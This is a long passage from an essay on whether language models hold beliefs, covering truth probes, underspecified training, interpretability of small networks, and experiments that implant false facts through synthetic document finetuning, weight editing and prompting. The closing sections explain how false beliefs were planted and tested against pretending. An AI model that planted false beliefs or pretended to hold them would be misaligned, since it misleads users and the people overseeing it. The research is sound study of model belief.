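Probes trained with labels avoid some of these problems, because the labels specify which feature to find. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, which can learn more complex patterns than linear probes, on statements about topics such as animals, companies and chemical elements. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained on all but one topic and tested on the one left out, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning facts about a single topic.

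Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of statements about scientific facts, a topic absent from their training data. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is below chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent.

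One explanation is that the probes had learned which words go together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark measured a similar effect in LLaMA-2-70B. The probability it assigned to statements that a city is in a country had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth, but the correlation was −0.63 for the negated statements, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes generalized better when they were trained on statements together with their negations or opposites. For the larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish statements correctly.

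Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, accounted for the failure with two directions instead of one, a general direction and a polarity direction. True statements lie on the same side along the general direction whether or not they contain "not", but switch sides along the polarity direction when they are negated statements rather than affirmative ones. They report that a classifier using both directions distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy.

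A little algebra shows how this produces results worse than chance. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the two directions are at right angles, and a statement's activations are a × t along the general direction and b × t × s along the polarity direction. A probe that subtracts averages over plain statements will combine the directions in the proportions a and b, so its score for any statement is

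a × (a × t) + b × (b × t × s) = (a² + s × b²) × t

This is (a² + b²) × t for plain statements, which always has the right sign. For negated statements it is (a² − b²) × t, which has the wrong sign whenever the polarity direction is stronger.

Poulis and colleagues found that the balance depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, the polarity direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 0.1. With these values as b² and a², the score for negated statements is −0.28 × t, so the probe should get them backward. Probes from layers 4 to 10 did get them backward, with AUROCs near 0. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, the two directions were about equally strong, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing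 and not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

### How far truth directions carry over

How well probes generalize also depends on the model's capability. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes generalized on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. They therefore attribute the earlier failures to the models rather than the probes. They set a low bar, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. But probes trained on simple statements also helped with trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55 percent of these correctly, and keeping only the answers that a probe marked as true raised the share to 64 percent.

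Bao and colleagues' results on negation are compatible with those of Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who seem to say the opposite in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, that the fault lies with the trained probe. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements, which tests whether any direction separates true negations from false ones, while Bao and colleagues tested whether that direction is the same as the one for plain statements. In a weaker model, the information may be present for both kinds of sentence but stored differently.

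Other changes did more damage. Haller and colleagues added typos, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated sentences into French and Spanish. Even when they trained new probes for each version, true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording grew less like ordinary text. Separation fell fastest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested, which had handled negation best in Bao and colleagues' experiment. A belief that Paris is in France shouldn't depend on perfect spelling. But the models' true-or-false answers also got worse, so part of the problem may be that the models could no longer interpret the sentences. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes would rarely occur in real use.

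Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty instead of the wording. Probes trained on statements about where a single city is did well on sentences that joined two such statements, but poorly on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on counting in lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but in a form that the probe trained on lists of two couldn't detect.

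Asking about a statement changed the direction too. For simple facts, the direction Poulis and colleagues found when the prompt began "Is the following correct?" was almost at right angles to the one they found for the bare statement. Perhaps models, like people, do something different when they have to judge a sentence than when they only read it. This is only a guess, because Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' answers. They also looked only at the last token of each prompt, in models with at most 9 billion parameters.

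A model may also have no view on whether a statement is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented places and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned whether this is true, but probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified such sentences as one or the other, even when the researchers gave the probes a way to abstain. Probes trained on all three kinds of statement did much better. In those probes, the directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, which suggests that a low score for truth can mean something other than disbelief.

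Together these results count against a single truth direction that works for every sentence, at least in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They also weaken the case for testing a probe on statements about cities and then trusting it on questions nobody can answer. The negation results are some evidence that the best current models may represent truth more uniformly, but the typo results don't support this.

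### True, widely believed or normal-sounding

Even a probe that worked on every sentence in these experiments might not be tracking truth. As with the accuracy standard, other properties coincide with truth on the settled facts that researchers can label. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, such as being commonly believed or asserted in textbooks. If some labels are wrong, a probe that tracks one of these properties may even score higher than one that tracks truth. One statement labeled true in Azaria and Mitchell's data is that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly correct.

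The labels also reflect what the researchers know, which may differ from what the model knows. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of a false statement that Bissau is in Congo. If a model never learned about Bissau, a probe trained to mark that statement as false learns to detect something other than the model's opinion.

Well-chosen statements can separate some of the rivals.

| Statement | True? | Likely as text? | Widely believed? |
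|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes | No |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | No | Yes | By many people |
| A banana is a berry, and a strawberry is not. | Yes | Less so | No |

The first statement doesn't separate truth from any of the alternatives. The second separates it from likely text, and Marks and Tegmark used statements like it to show that truth directions in larger models don't merely track probability. They acknowledge that they couldn't separate truth from what people commonly believe, since all their statements were uncontroversial. To do that, researchers need misconceptions like the third statement and surprising facts like the fourth. To rule out deference, they also need statements that follow a mistaken user's opinion.

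However, experts know about the Great Wall and the banana, so a probe that tracked expert opinion would pass all four. To separate expert opinion from truth, researchers would need a case where the model has worked out something that experts get wrong, and a way to confirm it. Developers have the same difficulty with the human simulator in the vault. Researchers could partly solve it by using a long calculation with an answer that surprises experts but that they can check afterward.

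### When the probe and the output disagree

Suppose a model outputs that cakes bake at 450°F, while a probe on its activations gives "cakes bake at 350°F" a probability of 0.95. The model may believe 350°F and be lying or playing a part. The probe may instead be responding to a familiar phrase, or reading information that has no effect on what the model does.

The numbers for UnifiedQA show how little a single disagreement can reveal. On a yes-or-no question, when the probe and the output disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that it is the probe is

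P(1 − Q) / [P(1 − Q) + Q(1 − P)]

where P is the probe's accuracy and Q is the output's. With ordinary prompts, P was 0.821 and Q was 0.804, so the probe would be right in about 53 percent of disagreements. With the misleading prompts the figure rises to about 68 percent. Real errors probably aren't independent, since hard questions are hard for both.

A probe isn't a better guide to belief just because it is right more often than the model's output. If the model sincerely states a false belief, the output reports that belief correctly, and a probe that finds the true answer misreports it. To tell whether the probe or the output matches the model's belief, researchers have to know how the model uses the internal state the probe reads.

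A model's output is not automatically reliable evidence of its beliefs either. The model could be lying, and the way researchers ask can distort its answer. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave models a multiple-choice question about each statement, the models tended to favor one option, and Qwen-2.5-14B chose "false" far too often. Burns and colleagues gained about five percentage points of accuracy just by correcting for this kind of bias in their models' outputs. If a probe disagrees with a biased answer, the probe could easily be the better predictor of what the model would do in other situations.

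More evidence can favor either the probe or the model's behavior as a guide to what the model believes. In the cake example, researchers could edit the state that the probe reads and see whether the model changes the temperature it recommends, the setting it gives an oven and its prediction of whether the cake will burn. If all three change together, the state plays much of the role of a belief, and the original answer of 450°F needs a separate explanation, such as an instruction in the prompt. If none of them changes and the model keeps setting ovens to 450°F, the probe has found information about cakes that the model isn't using, and the model's behavior is the better guide. If only the recommended temperature changes, the state may control what the model says about cakes without guiding its actions.

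## Models that pass the same tests and differ inside or on new inputs

Training the same model many times and comparing the results can show how much models that pass the same test can differ. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the same examples. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a final layer, which turns BERT's activations into an answer.

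The task was to decide how a second sentence relates to a first. "You have never outwitted me" contradicts "You outwitted me", for example, while "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". In a third kind of pair, the first sentence leaves the second open. On new pairs of the usual kind, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. On average, any two of them gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the pairs. If two models with 84 percent accuracy made their errors independently, and picked either wrong label equally often, they would agree on only about

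0.84² + 0.16² × ½ ≈ 0.72

or 72 percent of pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then tested sentence pairs that use the same words in a different order. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks for shared words will label it as implied. When subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent across the copies and averaged 19 percent, where guessing would give 50. Every copy did very well on sentences where the shared-words shortcut gives the right answer.

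Anyone who saw only the usual scores would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another. Concluding that all 100 could tell who visited whom would have been wrong for most of the copies.

### Why training leaves the choice open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Developers usually choose models by their scores on such data. When many models tie, which one they get depends on incidental choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

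Underspecification makes models trained on the same data differ from one another, whereas a flaw in the data should mislead them all in much the same way. One such flaw led a skin cancer classifier to rely on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious spots.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. At the start, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, each infected person passes it to β people per day and stays infectious for an average of D days. Infections then grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and early case counts reveal only this difference. Take two diseases:

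- One has β = 0.3 and D = 10, so it grows at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day.
- The other has β = 1.2 and D = 1, so it grows at 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 per day.

Both fit the early counts equally well. But the model's equations imply that the share of people infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD

which is about 30 percent for the first disease and 1.5 percent for the second. More precise counts from the same early weeks would hardly help to tell them apart, just as more paraphrases don't distinguish belief from deference. A study of how long patients stay infectious would settle it, because it measures D separately.

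D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the BERT experiment with a larger version of the model. They took five pretrained models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one 20 times. The 100 resulting models again had nearly the same scores on the usual test, from 83.4 to 84.4 percent, and again varied much more on most of the harder tests. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results. Accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' sentences had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the usual score, so choosing the model with the best usual score would have done almost nothing to improve accuracy on those sentences.

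These experiments concern the first of the three gaps between a transcript and a belief, the one between observed answers and dispositions. Researchers could tell the BERT copies apart by asking them different questions. Other experiments have tested for differences in how networks arrive at their answers.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns something like Newton's law.

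Researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It was trained only to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so a perfect score is 1.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

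F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on examples of the correct forces and had it predict forces in other cases. Then they ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the predictions. On five samples of solar systems the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which the distance between the planet and the sun makes no difference. When they gave a much simpler prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

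That comparison shows that the formula search works when the predictions are good. The five strange formulas for gravity may just be the best short summaries of five sets of errors, rather than laws the network contained. But a network that had Newton's law available should have needed only a few examples to start using it, and this one apparently didn't have it.

### A test of how a network generalizes

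Vafa and colleagues call their general method an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalize in one way rather than another from limited examples. Unlike the probes that read a model's activations, this one examines what a network does after a little more training. For the board game Othello, it works like this:

1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1. Two lists of moves that lead to the same position always get the same label.
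2. Fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves with their labels.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other lists of moves.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network generalizes by board position, it should nearly always predict the same label for two lists that lead to the same position, and often predict different labels for lists that lead to different positions.

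Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on Othello games, and it almost always picked legal moves. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was worse at telling different positions apart when they allowed the same legal moves, scoring 0.46, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed. They also fine-tuned a network to output the board itself. Its boards often had pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one.

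This makes sense, since a network that only has to produce legal moves gains little from tracking anything else. But it seems to conflict with Goldstein and Levinstein's main example, Othello-GPT, where probes recovered nearly the whole board and editing the activations changed its moves.

The two results may be compatible. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned their transformers to judge which color had more pieces on the board. The transformer trained on Othello games was right 95.6 percent of the time, and the one without that training 75.4 percent. So the trained network evidently had more information about the board than it needed to list the legal moves, but it didn't rely on that information when it generalized from a hundred arbitrary labels. We would expect a person's belief about the board to affect both tasks. Still, the method tests a network after further training, so it gives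 indirect evidence about the network's earlier state.

### Fitting an ellipse or computing a force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The network therefore started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, the best linear readout of the bins' positions had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't compute distances well, and it needs distances to compute gravity.

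Liu and colleagues therefore fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so the network would learn to tolerate its own small errors instead of compounding them. Their setup was also simpler, with one planet and a fixed sun.

With these changes, a network that could see 100 past positions still didn't represent forces precisely. Linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with an R² of only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for forces and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. An R² of 0.9 leaves a hundred times as much variation unexplained as an R² of 0.999.

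A little physics shows why two positions might favor forces. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

The network already has both positions, so it only has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit a curve through them and extend the curve.

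The two networks made similar kinds of predictions, but errors were lower with longer contexts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ellipse fitting being less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the less Newtonian representation.

The ranking might change on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a passing star knocks a planet into a new orbit. Two positions later, the force-based network would have all the information it normally uses, while the other network's input would still include 98 positions from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would handle novel situations better. They also relied on linear probes and didn't test whether the networks use what the probes found. Their experiment does establish that Vafa and colleagues' negative result depended on the design of the network and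 its inputs, and doesn't hold for transformers in general.

### Two ways to add hours

The best-known dispute over whether two networks use the same method concerns the addition people do with clocks. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the hours begin again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add this way on a dial with 59 hours. The networks learned to arrange the numbers around circles. On an ordinary clock face, each hour spans 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

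The clock method adds the angles. For example, 300° plus 90° is 390°, or a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1. To do this with coordinates, a network has to multiply, as in the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The pizza method avoids this multiplication by taking the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, about 0.26 of the way from the center to the rim. The numbers 8 and 5 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is at 195°, about 0.71 of the way out. The two midpoints are on the same line through the center, on opposite sides of it. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on that line, and each other sum has its own line. The network therefore only needs to find the line nearest the midpoint, which is the same as finding which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in.

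The two methods give slightly different scores to a candidate answer c. If θ stands for the angle of a number on the circle, the scores are

clock: cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

pizza: |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair. The pizza gives it 0.71 for 8 + 5 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the center of the circle and every answer scores zero. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so a pair that is opposite on one circle isn't opposite on another. In one pizza network, a single circle produced the right answer 32.8 percent of the time, and three circles together produced it 91.4 percent of the time.

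Attention ordinarily lets a transformer weigh its inputs differently in different contexts. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention tended to use the clock algorithm, while networks whose attention they held constant tended to use the pizza algorithm. This looked like a clear example of networks learning the same sums by different algorithms.

Two later papers by an overlapping group of researchers dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which concerns finding a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In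 the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a rough set of candidates, and only the correct answer fits all the sets well. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that use different data structures but both run breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network by visiting the nearest points first.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the two kinds of network differ little even in detail. They found the same disc of midpoints inside a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, they could only just distinguish the two designs statistically. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. Their argument covers only this task and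 assumes that neurons respond in simple waves, an assumption they support with good evidence.

Researchers with complete access to some very small networks reached opposite conclusions about whether two of the networks worked the same way. The disagreement is partly about what the networks compute and partly about how much detail a description needs before two methods count as different, a question that no measurement can settle.

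### Many explanations of one network

Even a single network can support several explanations of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try a huge number of possible explanations rather than stop at the first one that worked.

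They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give all the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical operation, such as "and" or "or". On average, about 536 interpretations fit a circuit's activations, for a total of more than 45,000.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its steps. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that A or B is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for A without B, then for B without A, and accept either. To test each match, they changed the activations that supposedly stood for an intermediate step and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they fit the network in 159 different ways.

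Even perfect results on an editing test, which are stronger evidence than a probe's score, were compatible with two different algorithms. Evidence from inside a model therefore may not settle the questions that its answers leave open.

These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. Also, a circuit that can do the task by itself may not be what the whole network normally relies on. A stricter test, requiring an explanation to account for everything the network does internally, might rule out many of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest something similar, though they doubt that a preference for simple explanations would be enough. They also point out that researchers may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict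 and control the network.

### Which differences matter for belief

Two models can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with what they believe. If one stores the right baking temperature for a cake in its tenth layer and another stores it in its twentieth, they differ only in implementation. The differences relevant to belief are in what a model's internal states represent and what the model is disposed to do.

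The BERT copies are disposed to behave differently, so any theory that attributes beliefs to them has to treat them differently. One copy's answers depend partly on who visited whom, while another's depend only on which words appear. It would be a mistake to explain the second copy's correct answers by saying that it understood the sentences.

The clock and the pizza are at the other extreme, because even if both methods occur, each represents the same two numbers and arrives at the same sum. This would be a difference in belief only under a theory that ties belief to a very specific mechanism. Someone who adds 8 and 5 on their fingers and someone who remembers the sum both believe that the answer is 13.

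However, a difference can affect behavior without mattering. A pizza network gives a weaker score to 10 + 3 than to 8 + 5, so its method does affect its confidence. That seems more like the card-sorting experiment, in which people were slower when the instructions contained two negations. A difference in speed or confidence can be evidence of how a system represents something without changing what it represents.

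The orbit networks are harder to classify. One represents the shape of a whole orbit, and the other represents the pull on a planet at one moment. If the networks could have beliefs, a representationalist could count these as different beliefs because their contents differ, even when the predictions are almost the same. Someone who thinks of belief as a pattern in behavior would want to know what each network predicts when the passing star arrives.

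In the cake example too, the belief depends on whether the model's state represents the right temperature or what the asker expects. This suggests that researchers can attribute a belief despite Méloux and colleagues' result, without first finding the one correct account of a model's circuits. They can check whether the accounts that pass their tests agree about what the relevant state represents. Suppose ten accounts disagree about which neurons are involved. If, according to all ten, the state represents the temperature at which cakes bake, the disagreement doesn't affect which belief to attribute. If, according to five of them, it represents the asker's opinion, then the evidence from inside the model doesn't settle what the model believes, and neither do its answers.

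### From small networks to large ones

None of the networks described so far is much like a current language model. BERT is far smaller, and McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned it for a single task. The networks for orbits, hours and XOR were not trained on language. A frontier model in 2026 would easily handle the doctor and lawyer example, so the 0.0 percent figure doesn't indicate how often such models fail.

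There are also reasons to expect large models to be less underspecified. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training on a wider range of sentences would leave fewer shortcuts that work, and large models train on an enormous range. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations per network when they trained networks on several logical operations at once, although the decline stopped being significant after four. A model that has to write recipes, correct other people's recipes and program ovens can't rely on as many shortcuts as one that only completes "bake at".

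But size itself has the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. D'Amour and colleagues note that a network with more parameters than training examples can always fit them in many ways. Training a hundred copies of a frontier model to compare them would be prohibitively expensive, so there is little direct evidence about which effect is stronger. Narrow fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat, and it can make models diverge in their values as well as their answers. I suspect that broad training mostly removes the crude shortcuts, and that the remaining differences appear in situations that are rare in both training and testing.

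Vafa and colleagues did run one small experiment on large language models, using o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are now old. They gave each model a planet's coordinates at 450 moments, with the sun at the origin. For ten of those moments they also gave the force on the planet, which they called only an "outcome", and they asked for the rest. Since the masses don't change within a solar system, the force multiplied by r² should stay the same. In their sample prompt the planet starts near (−26.06, −7.01), where r² is about 728.3 and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. By the time it reaches (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 656.5, so the outcome should be

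2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 / 656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test was limited and fairly hard, with only five solar systems and no hint that the numbers were forces. A physicist might miss the pattern too, at least at first. But all three models could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, and applied it in an ordinary homework problem. A question about gravity would have elicited the law, but a table of unlabeled numbers mostly didn't. To test whether a model believes a claim in a fuller sense than being able to state it, a tester has to include tasks where the claim is useful but the prompt doesn't mention it.

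## Implanted false facts as a test of belief

Tasks like these are easier to design for a claim that researchers have implanted in the model. Nobody knows exactly how a model came to answer that cakes bake at 350°F, but if researchers change it to answer 450°F, they know where the new answer came from. They can also produce the same answer in several ways, such as putting the claim in one model's prompt, training another model on it and telling a third to pretend, and then look for differences between the models. Because the claim is false, a test can separate what the model believes from what is true.

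Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts and measured belief depth, their term for how much an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. It has three parts: whether the model uses the claim in loosely related tasks (generality), whether the claim withstands scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether the model's activations for it resemble those for true statements (internal representation). They sorted the facts by how plausible the model would find them.

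| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Assad failed in December 2024 |

The 450°F cake counts as egregious, partly because its bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla.

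### Three ways to implant a claim

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where it is true. They then tried three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
- **Direct editing.** A method called AlphaEdit looks for the layer that holds a fact and alters its weights, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers broke each description into single-sentence claims and edited those.
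- **Synthetic document finetuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 documents that supported the claim, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama on these, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Direct editing did poorly throughout, often changing one detail of the story without changing the others that depended on it. Comparing prompting with finetuning is more informative.

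### From direct questions to oven code

The tests of the cake claim get further from the claim itself. The most direct is a question about what temperature to use. The practical tasks are to write code to run a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. The least direct tests are a question about safety rules in a commercial bakery and a request to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. That estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot bakers run them, so a model that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F should reason differently about it.

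Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fit the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded responses it found ambiguous. For the estimates, a response counted as evidence of the false belief only if it contained a specific detail, such as 450°F, while a general discussion of energy costs was ambiguous. The scores therefore cover only responses judged to fit one of the two claims, so a model that rarely mentioned temperature could still score highly.

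Prompted and finetuned models both used the false claims, except the egregious ones, at high rates in practical tasks. They also used them when answering indirect questions and making estimates. The finetuned models gave the same answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the synthetic documents were in English.

When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, it did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on the indirect tests. Someone who asked only direct questions would have concluded that the two models believed the implanted fact about equally.

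Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, found a similar gap. Their models recalled implanted facts well when asked directly, but often reasoned and acted on tasks as if they had never learned them. One remedy was to write documents closer to the task. For a task that involved rewriting TypeScript code, for example, the documents would discuss what European regulators want from TypeScript code. This can make a model use the fact, but success on the task is then weaker evidence that the model applies the fact generally, because training has already taught it the connection being tested.

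### Prompted and finetuned models under challenge

The prompted and finetuned models differ most when someone disputes the claim. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that the 2022 Kansas amendment had passed by 52 percent to 48, when voters had actually rejected it. They then told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe". The prompted model replied that voters had defeated the amendment, while the finetuned model repeated that it had passed.

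Across the facts, this instruction lowered the finetuned models' scores only slightly and the prompted models' scores substantially. The prompted models may have just been following the newer of two instructions, but that is also a reason to doubt that they had believed the claims before, since an instruction to be candid was enough to bring back the true answers.

Slocum and colleagues also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the false claims over several turns. Finetuned models mostly kept defending the claims, while prompted ones often abandoned them. A believer should resist only bad arguments. Claude's arguments in the Kansas debate were bad, because it mainly objected that such a narrow margin couldn't have had such immediate legal effects, and a narrow majority is still a majority. Good evidence had much more effect, and finetuned models often dropped the false account when a simulated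 web search returned the true one. However, a search that returned the false account moved the original model about as strongly, so the researchers attribute the effect to a general readiness to accept authoritative text.

Extra reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one transcript, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on the implanted 450°F. Models switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway through their reasoning at most 10 percent of the time. This may show conviction or, as the researchers also suggest, only that the models had not been trained to question themselves.

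The egregious facts were more fragile. One finetuned model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, so doubling the distance between two masses cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated this law and asked what was false, it picked out the law. Asking for an error doesn't always expose the implanted fact. The finetuned Kansas model responded to a similar request by disputing a detail of the abortion ban, not the false result.

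The gravity model evidently retained the inverse-square law and could use it in some situations, much like Jack with apartment 23-H. One could also say that the model accepted the inverse-cube law to solve problems but never believed it. Both descriptions fit its answers, and under neither does the model simply believe in inverse-cube gravity.

### Believing compared with pretending

A finetuned model might still be consistently pretending to believe the false fact. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions, but its score fell when they also told it to examine its reasoning.

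They then set up situations in which the false answer would cause real harm, so pretending conflicted with the model's training to avoid harm. For the subtle facts and the recent events, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the finetuned models did. This is a version of changing the stakes, with the usual weakness that a model may not treat the stakes as real. But both models were given the same description, so disbelief in the scenario wouldn't easily explain the difference.

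In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt said that a set of facts was false and that the model must pretend otherwise. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. Their explanation is that the training changed how the model plays roles rather than how it answers sincerely. So training a model to assert a claim need not implant it, and two models can learn to output the same sentence even if only one would still do so without the prompt.

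Labeling the documents as false had much less effect. Even when each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, training implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as before. The models could recognize the notice if asked about it. A commenter on *Negation Neglect*, a post about models that fail to learn negations, infers from results like this that the method works for surprising reasons and may be less reliable in future models.

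### Ordinary and adversarial probes

Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on 200 statements about general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. They counted a fact as implanted when the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Prompting and finetuning both did well by this standard, except on the most egregious facts. But prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged, which makes it hard to read belief directly from a probe. Their probe scores also fell more than those of finetuned models when the prompt included an instruction to scrutinize their beliefs, so the probe may have been detecting what the model was treating as true at that moment.

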